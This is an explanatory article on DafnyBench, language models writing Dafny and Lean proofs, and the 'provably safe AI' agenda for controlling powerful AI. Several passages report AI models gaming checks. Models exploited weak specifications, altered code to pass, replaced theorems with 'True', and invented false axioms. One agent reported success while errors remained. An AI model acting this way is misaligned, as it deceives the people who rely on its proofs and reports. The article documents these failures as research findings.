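# Chloe Loughridge on formal verification as a route to provably safe AI

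## What Loughridge and her coauthors proposed, and how it connects to provably safe AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking every step, that a program meets a written specification of what it should do. Testing runs a program on only a sample of inputs and can miss bugs that other inputs would trigger, whereas a proof covers every input. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others developed the underlying logic in the 1960s, as Tan (2026) recounts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. But verification is slow and few people can do it, so it is still used only for a narrow set of high-stakes software, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

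Chloe Loughridge studied whether AI could do that work while she was an undergraduate at Harvard. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 782 programs for measuring whether language models can supply what a program verifier needs to finish a proof. Loughridge shares first authorship with Qinyi Sun of MIT, and their names are listed alphabetically. The eight other authors include Nada Amin, who leads a programming-languages group at Harvard, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Nine months earlier, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued that humanity can control powerful AI only through mathematical proof. Loughridge's work bears on AI safety mainly through that argument, so it matters how much of it she and her other coauthors accepted.

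### How Dafny proves a program correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the code together with its specification, using the keyword `requires` for preconditions, which must hold before the code runs, and `ensures` for postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. Dafny turns the code and specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. This takes less work from the user than proof assistants such as Lean or Coq, where the user has to construct the proof explicitly. When the solver gets stuck, the user adds an annotation (called a "hint" in the 2024 preprint), an extra line stating an intermediate fact that helps the solver.

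Loughridge and her coauthors illustrate this with a method called LinearSearch, which looks for the first element of an array `a` that passes a test `P`. In the listing, the text after each double slash is explanation, which Dafny ignores.

```
method LinearSearch<T>(a: array<T>, P: T -> bool) returns (n: int)
  // n lies between 0 and the length of the array
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
  // n is the length, or the element at position n passes the test
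  ensures n == a.Length || P(a[n])
  // no element before position n passes the test
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> !P(a[i])
{
  // start at position 0 and continue to the end of the array
  n := 0;
  while n != a.Length
    // the range invariant
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length
    // the no-match-yet invariant
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> !P(a[i])
  {
    // stop if the current element passes, otherwise move on by one
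    if P(a[n]) { return; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The method has no precondition because it works on any array. (A binary search would need one requiring the array to be sorted.) Together, the three postconditions allow only one result: the position of the first element that passes, or the length of the array if none does. Without the last one, the specification would be nearly worthless, because a method that always returned the array's length without checking any elements would satisfy the other two, and Dafny would accept it as correct.

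The two lines marked `invariant` are annotations that give loop invariants, statements that are true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny uses them to verify the loop by mathematical induction, because it cannot check every pass individually when a loop may run any number of times.

Both invariants hold before the first pass, when n is 0. Zero is in range because no array has negative length, and no earlier element can have passed the test because there are no positions before 0.

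Suppose both invariants hold at the start of a pass. The loop is still running, so n differs from the length, and since n is at most the length, it must be smaller. Position n therefore exists. If the element there passes the test, the method returns, and all three postconditions are true: n is in range, its element passes, and no earlier one does. If the element fails, n goes up by one. The new n is still at most the length, because the old n was smaller. No element before the new n passes the test, because the no-match-yet invariant covered every position before the old n, and the program has just checked the element at the old n. So both invariants still hold after the pass.

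The only other way out of the loop is for n to reach the length of the array, which satisfies the second postcondition. The other two postconditions are the two invariants. Dafny also checks that the loop ends, by inferring without help that the distance from n to the end of the array shrinks by one on each pass.

In an appendix, Loughridge and her coauthors show that Dafny can no longer verify a binary search once its two invariants are removed, even though the executable code is unchanged and correct. Dafny reports an array index that may be out of range and a postcondition it cannot prove. For the DafnyBench task, the researchers strip the annotations from programs that verify and ask a language model to put back enough of them for Dafny to succeed.

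Loughridge's two other papers on the subject came out of work with Amin. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024), on which Loughridge was a middle author, uses a language model to write whole verified programs in Dafny and Coq. The model extends a partial program until the verifier can check it. The search discards any extension that fails, because no later addition could fix it, and adds any that passes to a search tree, from which the model may continue. A partial program that passes may still not lead to a complete verified one. The aim was to let users concentrate on specifications and leave the code and proofs to the machine.

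*dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024) addresses the narrower task of annotating existing code. The tool uses a model to generate candidate annotations, tries each at every legal place in the method, keeps the first that Dafny accepts, and repeats until the proof succeeds or the attempts run out. This makes the model's task easier because its output doesn't have to specify where each annotation goes.

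### The argument from cost

DafnyBench opens with the failures of testing. An Ariane 5 rocket exploded because of bugs that major testing efforts had missed, and a security hole in the Bash shell, a basic component of Unix systems, went undiscovered for 25 years. Verification can rule out such errors where the specification covers them, but Loughridge and her colleagues observe that few people use it, because verifying code can easily take more than ten times the human work of writing it. The tools are also hard to learn, which limits how many people can do the work. They expect AI to take over much of this labour soon, and perhaps all of it one day. The cost would then fall to "near-zero", far more developers would verify their code, and buggy software would become much rarer. They imagine verification as a routine last step of the compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine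 can run.

These forecasts depend on one another, and the benchmark tests part of one by measuring whether a model can annotate a program that someone else has already specified and written. The tenfold figure has no cited source. Tan, whose thesis Tegmark supervised, puts the ratio of proof to code in published projects at between 3:1 and 10:1. That is the same order of magnitude, but it measures the length of the proofs, not the hours people spent on them.

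The "near-zero" claim is harder to defend. Writing the specification and finding the proof both take a lot of work, and even if proofs took no effort, someone would still have to write the specification. That can be slow even in pure mathematics. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a recent theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean, expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in the language, according to Tan. Loughridge and her coauthors list among DafnyBench's limitations that it does not test whether a model can turn a plain-language description into a formal specification, a skill they regard as demanding and crucial. Poesia and colleagues go further and concede that annotations are often not the main difficulty in writing verified Dafny programs.

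The same difficulty had already appeared in VerMCTS, where the model wrote both the statement to prove and the proof, so it could succeed by proving the wrong thing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues guarded against this by adding a second statement, hidden from the model, that would verify only if the model had proved the property they had asked for. This works when the researchers know the right property beforehand, but a developer who hopes to avoid writing specifications does not have that property ready.

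In DafnyBench, Loughridge and her coauthors base their optimism on an analogy with automated theorem proving, where AI produces formal proofs about mathematics. In both fields, finding a proof is hard but checking one is mechanical, so a model can fail many times at no risk because the checker will reject any proof that does not hold. Benchmarks for theorem proving had grown to more than 100,000 theorems, and success rates had climbed to over 82%. On this view, software verification lacked data, since its largest comparable collections held 66 and 153 programs.

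Half of the analogy has held up very well. By 2026 Tan could cite open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an AI system had proved in Lean after people had failed for decades. He also explains how software differs. There is orders of magnitude less verified code than formal mathematics, the possible solutions have less structure for a search to exploit, and somebody usually has to work out the specification along with the program, whereas a famous conjecture already has an agreed statement.

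### The agenda that Tegmark brought

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, wanted proofs to be easy to produce for a different reason. They assumed an adversary more intelligent than any human, which would find and exploit any flaw, and they looked for a defence that intelligence could not defeat. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so they proposed that powerful AI act only through proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, running on hardware built to execute nothing else. Neural networks would do the learning, but most of the deployed software would be conventional code, because the networks' inner workings look too messy to verify.

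Producing such code takes four steps, and people keep charge of only one of them.

| Step | Who does it in the plan | Position in 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the algorithm and knowledge | Machine learning | Already better than people at many tasks, but the result sits in a network nobody can read |
| Write the specification | People, with AI helping to catch omissions | Feasible for some security properties; nobody can yet formalise "don't harm humans" |
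| Write the code | AI, either directly or by extracting what a trained network has learned | Hard; models were useful assistants but made mistakes |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI, with a short, simple program checking the proof | Hard; people had managed it for an entire operating-system kernel, with enormous effort |

Extracting what a network has learned is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Tegmark described a small example of the whole process in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk he gave not long after the 2023 paper. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, a task whose specification nobody disputes. An automated procedure then extracted the network's method as Python code, and a proof in Dafny established that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in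 training.

DafnyBench covers a limited part of the table's last row. It provides the algorithm, the specification and the code, and a proof exists for every program because each one verified before the researchers removed its annotations.

The 2023 paper ends with a list of challenge problems for readers who want to help. The first is "Automate formal verification". The second, "Develop verification benchmarks", calls for a large database of correct programs with formal specifications and proofs, modelled on those that had helped theorem proving. Tegmark and Omohundro also single out Dafny as a great example of people and machines sharing the work of proof. Someone following these suggestions in late 2023 could well have built something like DafnyBench.

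### What connects the two papers

Yet the June 2024 preprint of DafnyBench does not cite *Provably Safe Systems* among its 41 references. Loughridge and her coauthors write about unreliable software, whether written by people or language models, and do not discuss how to control an AI more capable than its makers. Readers have to infer the connection from Tegmark's coauthorship of both papers, the challenge problems, and similar passages in the two texts.

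The resemblance is close. Both papers use security flaws in ssh, a tool for logging in to remote computers, and in the Bash shell to show that even fundamental software fails. Both cite the same result in theorem proving and note that good programmers have an informal proof in mind as they write code. Both also wrongly cite the Heartbleed bug as a flaw in ssh, when it was in OpenSSL, a separate piece of software that encrypts web traffic. Two groups of authors might choose the same example independently, but they are less likely to make the same mistake about it, so Tegmark most likely carried the material from one introduction to the other.

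Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) repeat the case for verification that takes little work in *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Loughridge did not coauthor. They use almost the same words, including the description of a compiler that verifies as its final step. Vericoding is their term for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Tegmark is the last author, and eight of the thirteen authors belong to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which works with his group. Seth Ahrenbach, a coauthor of DafnyBench, had joined the foundation by January 2025.

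Tegmark then drew the connection in public in November 2025, in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025). He proposed that people stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks and use them to write verified software instead. As evidence that this was becoming practical, he said that success at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% is the best score in the original DafnyBench paper, so Tegmark was using a result that Loughridge helped to produce as an argument for the agenda. The 96% includes every program that at least one of several models solved; Bursuc and colleagues give 89% for the best single model.

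Loughridge is not known to have argued in any post, talk or thesis that formal verification is a route to provably safe AI. In the abstract of the journal version of *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed "hints" to "annotations" but still did not mention AI safety. The DafnyBench team presented the benchmark at a workshop for Dafny researchers in Denver in January 2025, in a session on verified code synthesis that also included VerMCTS and dafny-annotator. In her papers, Loughridge makes a case for more reliable software, and the strength of the claim varies with her coauthors. In *DafnyBench*, which she wrote with Tegmark and others, the cost of verification was to fall to near zero. In dafny-annotator, later in 2024, she, Poesia and Amin wrote that better tools "might drastically lower the cost", and that verification should then attract a wider audience as proof automation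 improves.

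## Experiments: can language models write the proofs?

Language models can now write most of the annotations Dafny needs to verify short programs that already have a specification. The best score by a single system on DafnyBench rose from 68% in June 2024 to 93% in June 2026, and researchers have moved on to harder tests in which the model writes the program as well as the proof. These scores may overstate what models can do, because models have passed tests by altering the code or exploiting weak specifications, and they may have seen some of the test programs in training.

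### The 2024 baseline

Loughridge and colleagues took their 782 programs from three sources. Most of them, 556, came from about 15,000 public Dafny files collected from GitHub, all from before the end of 2023. The researchers removed near-duplicates and files that failed to verify, then dropped any that lacked postconditions or annotations. Another 62 came from Clover, a set of textbook examples, and 164 from dafny-synthesis, a set of basic Python exercises that other researchers had translated into Dafny.

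When they stripped out the assertions and loop invariants, they left no mark at the gaps, and the model had to return the full program. It had up to ten attempts and saw Dafny's error message after each failure. An attempt succeeded only if it met three conditions:

- Dafny verified the program.
- The model had kept all the preconditions and postconditions.
- The model had not used `{:verify false}`, which switches the check off, or `assume false`, which has Dafny assume a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

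Claude 3 Opus did best, with 67.8%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 59.8%, GPT-4o reached 59.3%, and CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, reached 28.0%. These figures overstate the models' ability, because Dafny could verify 26.9% of the programs with no annotations. If Opus passed all of those, the other 40.9 points of its score came from the 73.1% that needed annotations, so it solved about 56% of them. (If it broke some of the easy programs while rewriting them, it solved a larger share of the hard ones.) The same calculation gives 44% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for CodeLlama.

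The best models succeeded on about 54% of programs on the first try and levelled off near 65% after about five tries. Loughridge and colleagues concluded that the models either made poor use of Dafny's error messages or struggled with the task itself. Success rates were also lower for longer programs and for those missing more annotation.

### Using the verifier to guide a search

Even when a model learns little from error messages, the verifier can still filter its guesses. Loughridge's two other papers both took this approach.

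dafny-annotator builds up a proof one accepted annotation at a time. It tries each invariant the model proposes on every loop, and each assertion after every statement. Dafny only has to prove that the new line holds there, even if it cannot yet prove the whole method, and the next round starts from the extended program.

In the LinearSearch example, the tool would have to add the range invariant first and the no-match-yet invariant in a later round. The no-match-yet invariant mentions `a[i]` for every `i` below `n`, so Dafny will reject it until the range invariant establishes that `n` never exceeds the length of the array. Because the tool tests one line at a time, it cannot add two invariants that Dafny can prove only together.

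Poesia and colleagues tested the tool on 83 programs that Dafny could not verify without annotations. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, it solved 15.7% of them. To train the model further, the researchers removed annotations from annotated programs one at a time, and each removal gave an example of a program and its missing line. Training on 1,000 existing programs did not change the score.

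They then had GPT-4o invent new programs. It proposed ideas, implemented them in Dafny, added annotations and suggested small changes, while Dafny checked each step. For $10 this produced 699 programs, of which only 46 verified completely, and 923 distinct annotations. Training on the existing and synthetic programs together raised the score to 50.6%, or 42 programs out of 83. Every test program needed help, so the fair comparison is with the estimated 56% for Claude 3 Opus, a far larger model. Synthetic data did not help consistently, though. CodeLlama 7B scored 39.8% after training on all the existing programs, with or without the synthetic ones.

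VerMCTS searches a tree whose nodes are partial programs. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. The usual method judges a position by playing out many possible continuations, which here would take many expensive calls to the language model. VerMCTS uses the verifier's verdict instead: +1 if the code passes so far and −1 if it fails. Each verdict also counts towards the average score of every node above it in the tree. At each step the search follows the branch with the highest value of

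average score + p × c × √(log(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to this node)

The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely visited, so the search keeps returning to them. The constant c sets the strength of this effect. The weight p is 1 for ordinary branches and lower for a branch that prompts the model for an alternative continuation. The search therefore tends to go deeper before it goes wider, but it can always backtrack from a dead end.

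Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried this on 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq. One was to write a function that removes additions of zero from arithmetic expressions and prove that their values stay the same. Within a limit of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces), VerMCTS had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than repeatedly sampling whole programs from the same model. In Coq, repeated sampling solved none of the problems within that limit. A method called Reflexion, which showed the model its errors, did worst. This fits the early plateau on DafnyBench, as the models of the time gained little from reading the verifier's explanations.

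### Scores since 2025

That weakness has largely gone. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model proposes annotations, Dafny checks them, and a second model looks for cheating. The system also keeps notes on what earlier attempts revealed. With GPT-5.5 it verified 88.9% of DafnyBench, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt, which is almost the same as the best first-try result of 2024. Feedback added 34 points for GPT-5.5, against about 14 for Claude 3 Opus. The set-ups differ, and AxDafny allowed up to 20 attempts, but GPT-5.5's advantage clearly came from repairing its mistakes.

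Better tools helped older models too. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by 16 points to 86.2%. It deletes invariants that Dafny cannot prove, then checks whether the rest are enough. It also gives the model eight general proof tricks written by an expert, which accounted for about ten points of the final score.

| Test on DafnyBench | Model and set-up | Programs verified |
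|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues, June 2024 | No model | 26.9% |
| Loughridge and colleagues, June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 86.2% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | 92.7% |

Like the 96% that Tegmark quoted, the headline results of the vericoding benchmark pool the successes of several models. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications for it. Together, nine models solved 82% of the tasks tested in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Like Dafny, Verus relies on an automatic solver, but its proofs must also account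 for details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them.

The Lean figure depended heavily on how the researchers ran the models. For *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, another MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) selected 423 of the better Lean tasks. In the original set-up, with five attempts and no reasoning before the answer, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. Yao then let the same model reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with ten model calls and 95.0% with fifty.

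Yao also tested whether tree search would improve on the plain loop. In his designs, a supervising model, rather than a verifier's score, chose which approach to pursue. The best design reached 88.2% with GPT-5.4, below the loop's 95.0%. Tree search was faster on some problems that required a change of strategy, but it interrupted the long, steady work that the hardest proofs required. This doesn't overturn the VerMCTS result, which concerned a much weaker model and a different kind of search, but it suggests that elaborate search matters less once a model can learn from its own failures.

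### How well the theorem-proving analogy holds

Yao's result also bears on the analogy behind DafnyBench, that AI would come to verify software as it had come to prove theorems. Bursuc and colleagues report that in August 2025 a system called Seed-Prover proved 99.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. A month later, the nine models they tested together solved only 27% of the vericoding tasks in Lean. But Seed-Prover was a specialised system, while the nine were general-purpose models that had only five attempts each at most of the tasks. GPT-5.4's rise to 95% on a selection of the same tasks suggests that much of the gap came from the set-up.

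In autumn 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked Lean proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. These proofs support the analogy's premise that a model can search freely when a checker rejects its mistakes. They are weaker evidence about software, where a program can meet its specification and still be useless.

Breen and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned 250 competition programming problems into Dafny specifications and had AxDafny write the programs and proofs. AxDafny produced verified programs for 56.4% of the problems, ranging from 75% of the easy ones to 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 alone managed 11.6% in a single attempt. The researchers then translated the verified programs into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Only 32 of the 75 verified easy solutions and 6 of the 52 medium ones passed. All the failures came from exceeding the time or memory limit,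 not from wrong answers. The translation into Python caused some of the slowness, but the specifications also had no speed requirements, so the model was free to choose slow programs that were easier to prove correct.

The analogy also weakens when researchers use a verifier to train models. In mathematics, systems such as DeepSeek-Prover improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward when the proof checker accepts its proof. Tan tried this in Dafny with a 7-billion-parameter model and 618 programming tasks from the vericoding benchmark. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, on a scale where a verified program scored 1 and one that only compiled scored 0.1.

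When Tan read some of the outputs, he found that the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because each met its specification.

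Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 usable Dafny tasks in the benchmark and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful and neither gave too much away nor made the task trivial. The average reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. A larger model with up to four attempts per task finished at 31.1% verified, but 87 of 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first try. After a failure, the model often submitted an almost empty program. Learning from a verifier's messages therefore seems to require a stronger model than the ones Tan could afford to train.

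### Loopholes, memorised answers and small programs

Tan's filter also casts some doubt on the 82% for Dafny. The filter removed easy tasks as well as bad ones and relied on a model's judgement, so it doesn't show that half the tasks were faulty. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. The proofs in those solutions were valid, but they proved something other than what the task's designers had intended.

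DafnyBench had a different loophole. Its rules protected the preconditions and postconditions but did not check that the code itself stayed the same. Banerjee and colleagues show a model making the program it was supposed to annotate easier to verify by changing a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`. DafnyPro closes this loophole by removing the new annotations from the model's answer and comparing the rest with the original program. The researchers think such changes inflated earlier scores, but they don't say by how much.

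They also found that 70 of the 782 programs had stopped compiling when the DafnyBench team deleted the annotations, which lowered scores. Repairing these programs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result by 3.6 points. Differences of a few points between the systems in the table therefore mean little, especially as the groups applied different checks. The rise of more than 20 points since 2024 is too large for the repairs alone to explain.

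Memorisation is harder to rule out. Most of DafnyBench came from public GitHub repositories, where the complete annotated programs were already available. A model trained on them could reproduce the missing lines from memory. Loughridge and colleagues acknowledged that this might inflate results. They listed the repositories they had used and advised against testing models trained on them, but outsiders generally cannot check what a commercial model was trained on.

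One remedy is to write new problems. TACoDafny, presented at a Dafny workshop during the programming languages conference POPL in 2026, automatically generates verification tasks from descriptions of programming exercises. Its first run produced 76 programs from 200 problems on the practice site LeetCode. The Dafny versions are new, although solutions to the exercises in other languages are easy to find.

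The best evidence against memorisation comes from 62 tasks in the vericoding benchmark that involve arithmetic with very large numbers, of the kind used in cryptography. Bursuc and colleagues wrote these tasks from scratch and released them in September 2025, after GPT-5.4's stated training cutoff of 31 August. GPT-5.4 still solved 54 of them in Lean. Yao cautions that the tasks could have entered a later stage of its training. He also considers the benchmark close to saturated and calls for harder problems drawn from recent human-written code.

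The existing tests are small by the standards of working software. DafnyBench programs average about 1,900 characters and each fits in one file, and models can usually solve a vericoding task in under 100 lines. A proof in a larger project may depend on definitions and earlier results in many files. Tan obtained only weak preliminary results on proofs from a real cryptography library. All these benchmarks also give the model a formal specification to start from.

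## Experience in practice: would cheap proofs make verified code common?

In 2026, small teams with AI agents verified cryptographic code and rebuilt the proof of a compiler in weeks, sometimes hours. Experts had already agreed on what these programs should do. For most other software, nobody has written down precisely what it should do, so making proofs easier to produce is unlikely on its own to make verified code common.

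### What remains when proofs are free

To build and maintain a verified program, people have to write the specification, write the code, prove that the code meets the specification, check that the specification expresses what they wanted, and repair the proofs when the code changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the specification costs 2 units, the code 1 and the proof 10, ignoring checking and upkeep. If AI makes proofs free, the total falls from 13 to 3, and the specification accounts for two thirds of what remains. The project still costs three times as much as the same code with no specification. A developer will pay the extra 2 units only if doing so saves at least that much in bugs, testing and review.

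In the best-known projects, proof took by far the most work. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took 20 person-years to verify and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about half a working day per line of code. The trading firm Jane Street gives 25 person-years, though half a day per line fits the lower figure better. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. Its first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

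Wang and colleagues used AI agents to move a later, larger version of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), Sun, Fong and colleagues had an agent write a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp supervised agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification.

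| Project | Effort with AI | Effort without AI | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert in Lean (Wang and colleagues) | About six weeks, one expert directing many agents | About three person-years for the much smaller first version | The existing Rocq definitions, theorems and proofs |
| curve25519-dalek (Sun and colleagues) | 11.4 hours of machine time and $467 | Five months, three people | Specifications of the public functions, a library of trusted facts, and the order of work |
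| FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme (Philipp) | About six hours of supervision | About six weeks for a junior developer | Direction and review; the agent wrote the specification |

None of these comparisons is controlled. Sun and colleagues warn that their two figures are not directly comparable, because the 11.4 hours began only after people had prepared everything in the last column, while the five months are calendar time. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports a smaller saving. Verifying the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which enforces rules about memory access, took 27 working days with AI, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without it.

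Philipp calculates a roughly 40-fold saving for FrodoKEM, or 20-fold after counting review and the time spent preparing the agent's instructions. Eliminating the proof work alone could not save that much in the illustration above. The agents saved more because they also wrote the code and the specifications, though some of the specifications were wrong or incomplete.

### Can models write the specification?

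Loughridge and her coauthors left specification writing out of DafnyBench but proposed a way to score it. A good specification should accept test cases that pair an input with a right answer and reject test cases that pair an input with a wrong answer.

When LinearSearch looks for the first number above 4 in the array 3, 5, 8, the right answer is position 1, counting from zero. The last postcondition in its specification requires that no earlier element passes the test. Without it, the specification would still accept 1, but it would also accept 2, where there is a later match, and 3, the length of the array. A negative test case with either wrong answer would expose the omission, but like all testing, this catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to try.

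An early measurement comes from Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks with one attempt at each. It wrote sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, meaning roughly that they ruled out wrong behaviour without ruling out right behaviour, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs. Models have become far better at proof since then, but no checker can determine whether a specification captures what someone wanted.

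In two of Philipp's projects, SPARK's prover accepted programs that contained mistakes. The FrodoKEM code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. In an implementation of SSH, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The prover only had to show that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows, and no specification covered the properties that were wrong. Ordinary testing caught both mistakes. Official test data exposed the one in FrodoKEM, and the one in SSH was found when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

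Wang and colleagues met the problem on a larger scale. While translating CompCert, their agents replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and the Lean files still compiled. A separate set of agents found the empty statements by comparing the translation with the Rocq original, before anyone worked on the proofs. New software can't be checked this way because its specification has no original to compare with.

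People only have to read some of the specifications, though. Microsoft is rewriting parts of its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying them in Lean. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), reviewers must check that the formal specification matches the published standard and that the conditions on the public functions are right. They can ignore loop invariants and other internal statements, because Lean checks those. A model can therefore write the internal specifications at little risk, as long as people control the top-level ones.

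### Verifying production code

The Beneficial AI Foundation has worked on curve25519-dalek in both Verus and Lean. It wanted to verify the library's main functions and to learn how to make verification "quicker, cheaper and commonplace", in the words of its *Curve25519-dalek* project page. In Tan's early tests, GPT-5-mini reproduced only 17 of 65 Lean proofs from the library.

Sun and colleagues got much further in August 2026, after a false start. An early version of their system reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. When they audited the result, they found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false. Five others broke proofs in neighbouring modules. The agent's written instructions prohibited both. The only rule it always obeyed was the ban on changing the specification, which was also the only rule that a program enforced.

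The researchers then enforced the other rules automatically. With these checks and some search tools, Claude Fable 5 completed the proof in the 11.4 hours given in the table. Without them, the same model ran for over seven hours, cost $1,117 and reported success while seven errors remained. For a second library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, the researchers wrote the specification themselves from the published standard. The proofs then took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

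In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a joint effort to verify a larger target, the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). They planned to verify the abstract protocol and the individual functions separately, then connect them. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) assigned the specifications to people and the proofs to agents, as in his 2023 plan with Omohundro.

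By November, Google DeepMind had made that connection for part of the code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the machine code that a processor runs, so their result does not depend on the compiler being correct. The proofs cover the handshake in which two users establish a shared key and the procedure that keeps changing their keys as they exchange messages. They apply to a test program for one-to-one messaging, not to all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

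The work took four weeks, according to a Wired report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The researchers also ran the system on old versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, and it correctly identified the vulnerabilities. Models helped translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.

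That review took a lot of work. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. Lean cannot check whether those 26,000 lines are right. They make up only 0.4% of the total, but they are three times as long as seL4's C code.

### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof covers one version of a program, and most software changes constantly. Signal's engineers already have to deal with this for one component, the core of the code that protects messages against future quantum computers. The verification company Cryspen helped prove properties of this component, such as that it cannot crash in certain ways. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs run again whenever an engineer changes the code, and flag any change that breaks them.

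Agents may soon do most of these repairs. After moving CompCert to Lean, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiler produce faster programs. It built 106 variants with complete proofs. Programs compiled by the chosen variant ran 11.7% faster than those compiled by the original CompCert, although the Lean version already had part of that gain. In all this work the main theorem stayed the same. When developers change what a program should do, they have to revise the specification, and a model cannot determine the new specification by searching for a proof.

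Machine-written proofs may also be hard for people to maintain. Sun and colleagues call this a pressing open question, and under Tegmark's plan for Signal, people would check that the agents' proofs are readable and easy to maintain.

### Will verification go mainstream?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that cheaper proofs would make verified code common. He argues that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs cheaper, and it also produces large amounts of code that people would have to review if it weren't verified. He accepts that the difficulty will move to specifications, but considers writing one far easier than writing a proof by hand. He suspects that culture will eventually be the limit, because developers will take time to notice that formal verification has become practical.

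Jane Street has changed its mind for similar reasons. Yaron Minsky, who works there, wrote in June 2026 that he had spent 25 years telling people the firm was not interested in formal methods, and that it was now hiring a formal methods team. He expects proofs to reduce the work of reviewing agent-written code and to give agents better feedback as they write. The plan has no results yet, and Jane Street is unusual in that it controls its own version of the programming language OCaml and has programmers who complain when new type-system features arrive late. Nada Amin, Loughridge's coauthor, also has a company in this area, Midspiral.

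The main objection comes from Galois, a company that has tried to sell verification to clients. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, cryptography, parsers and microkernels are a small, unrepresentative group whose correct behaviour, unlike that of a web browser or word processor, is mathematically clean, widely agreed and fairly stable. When Galois asks clients whether their system should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

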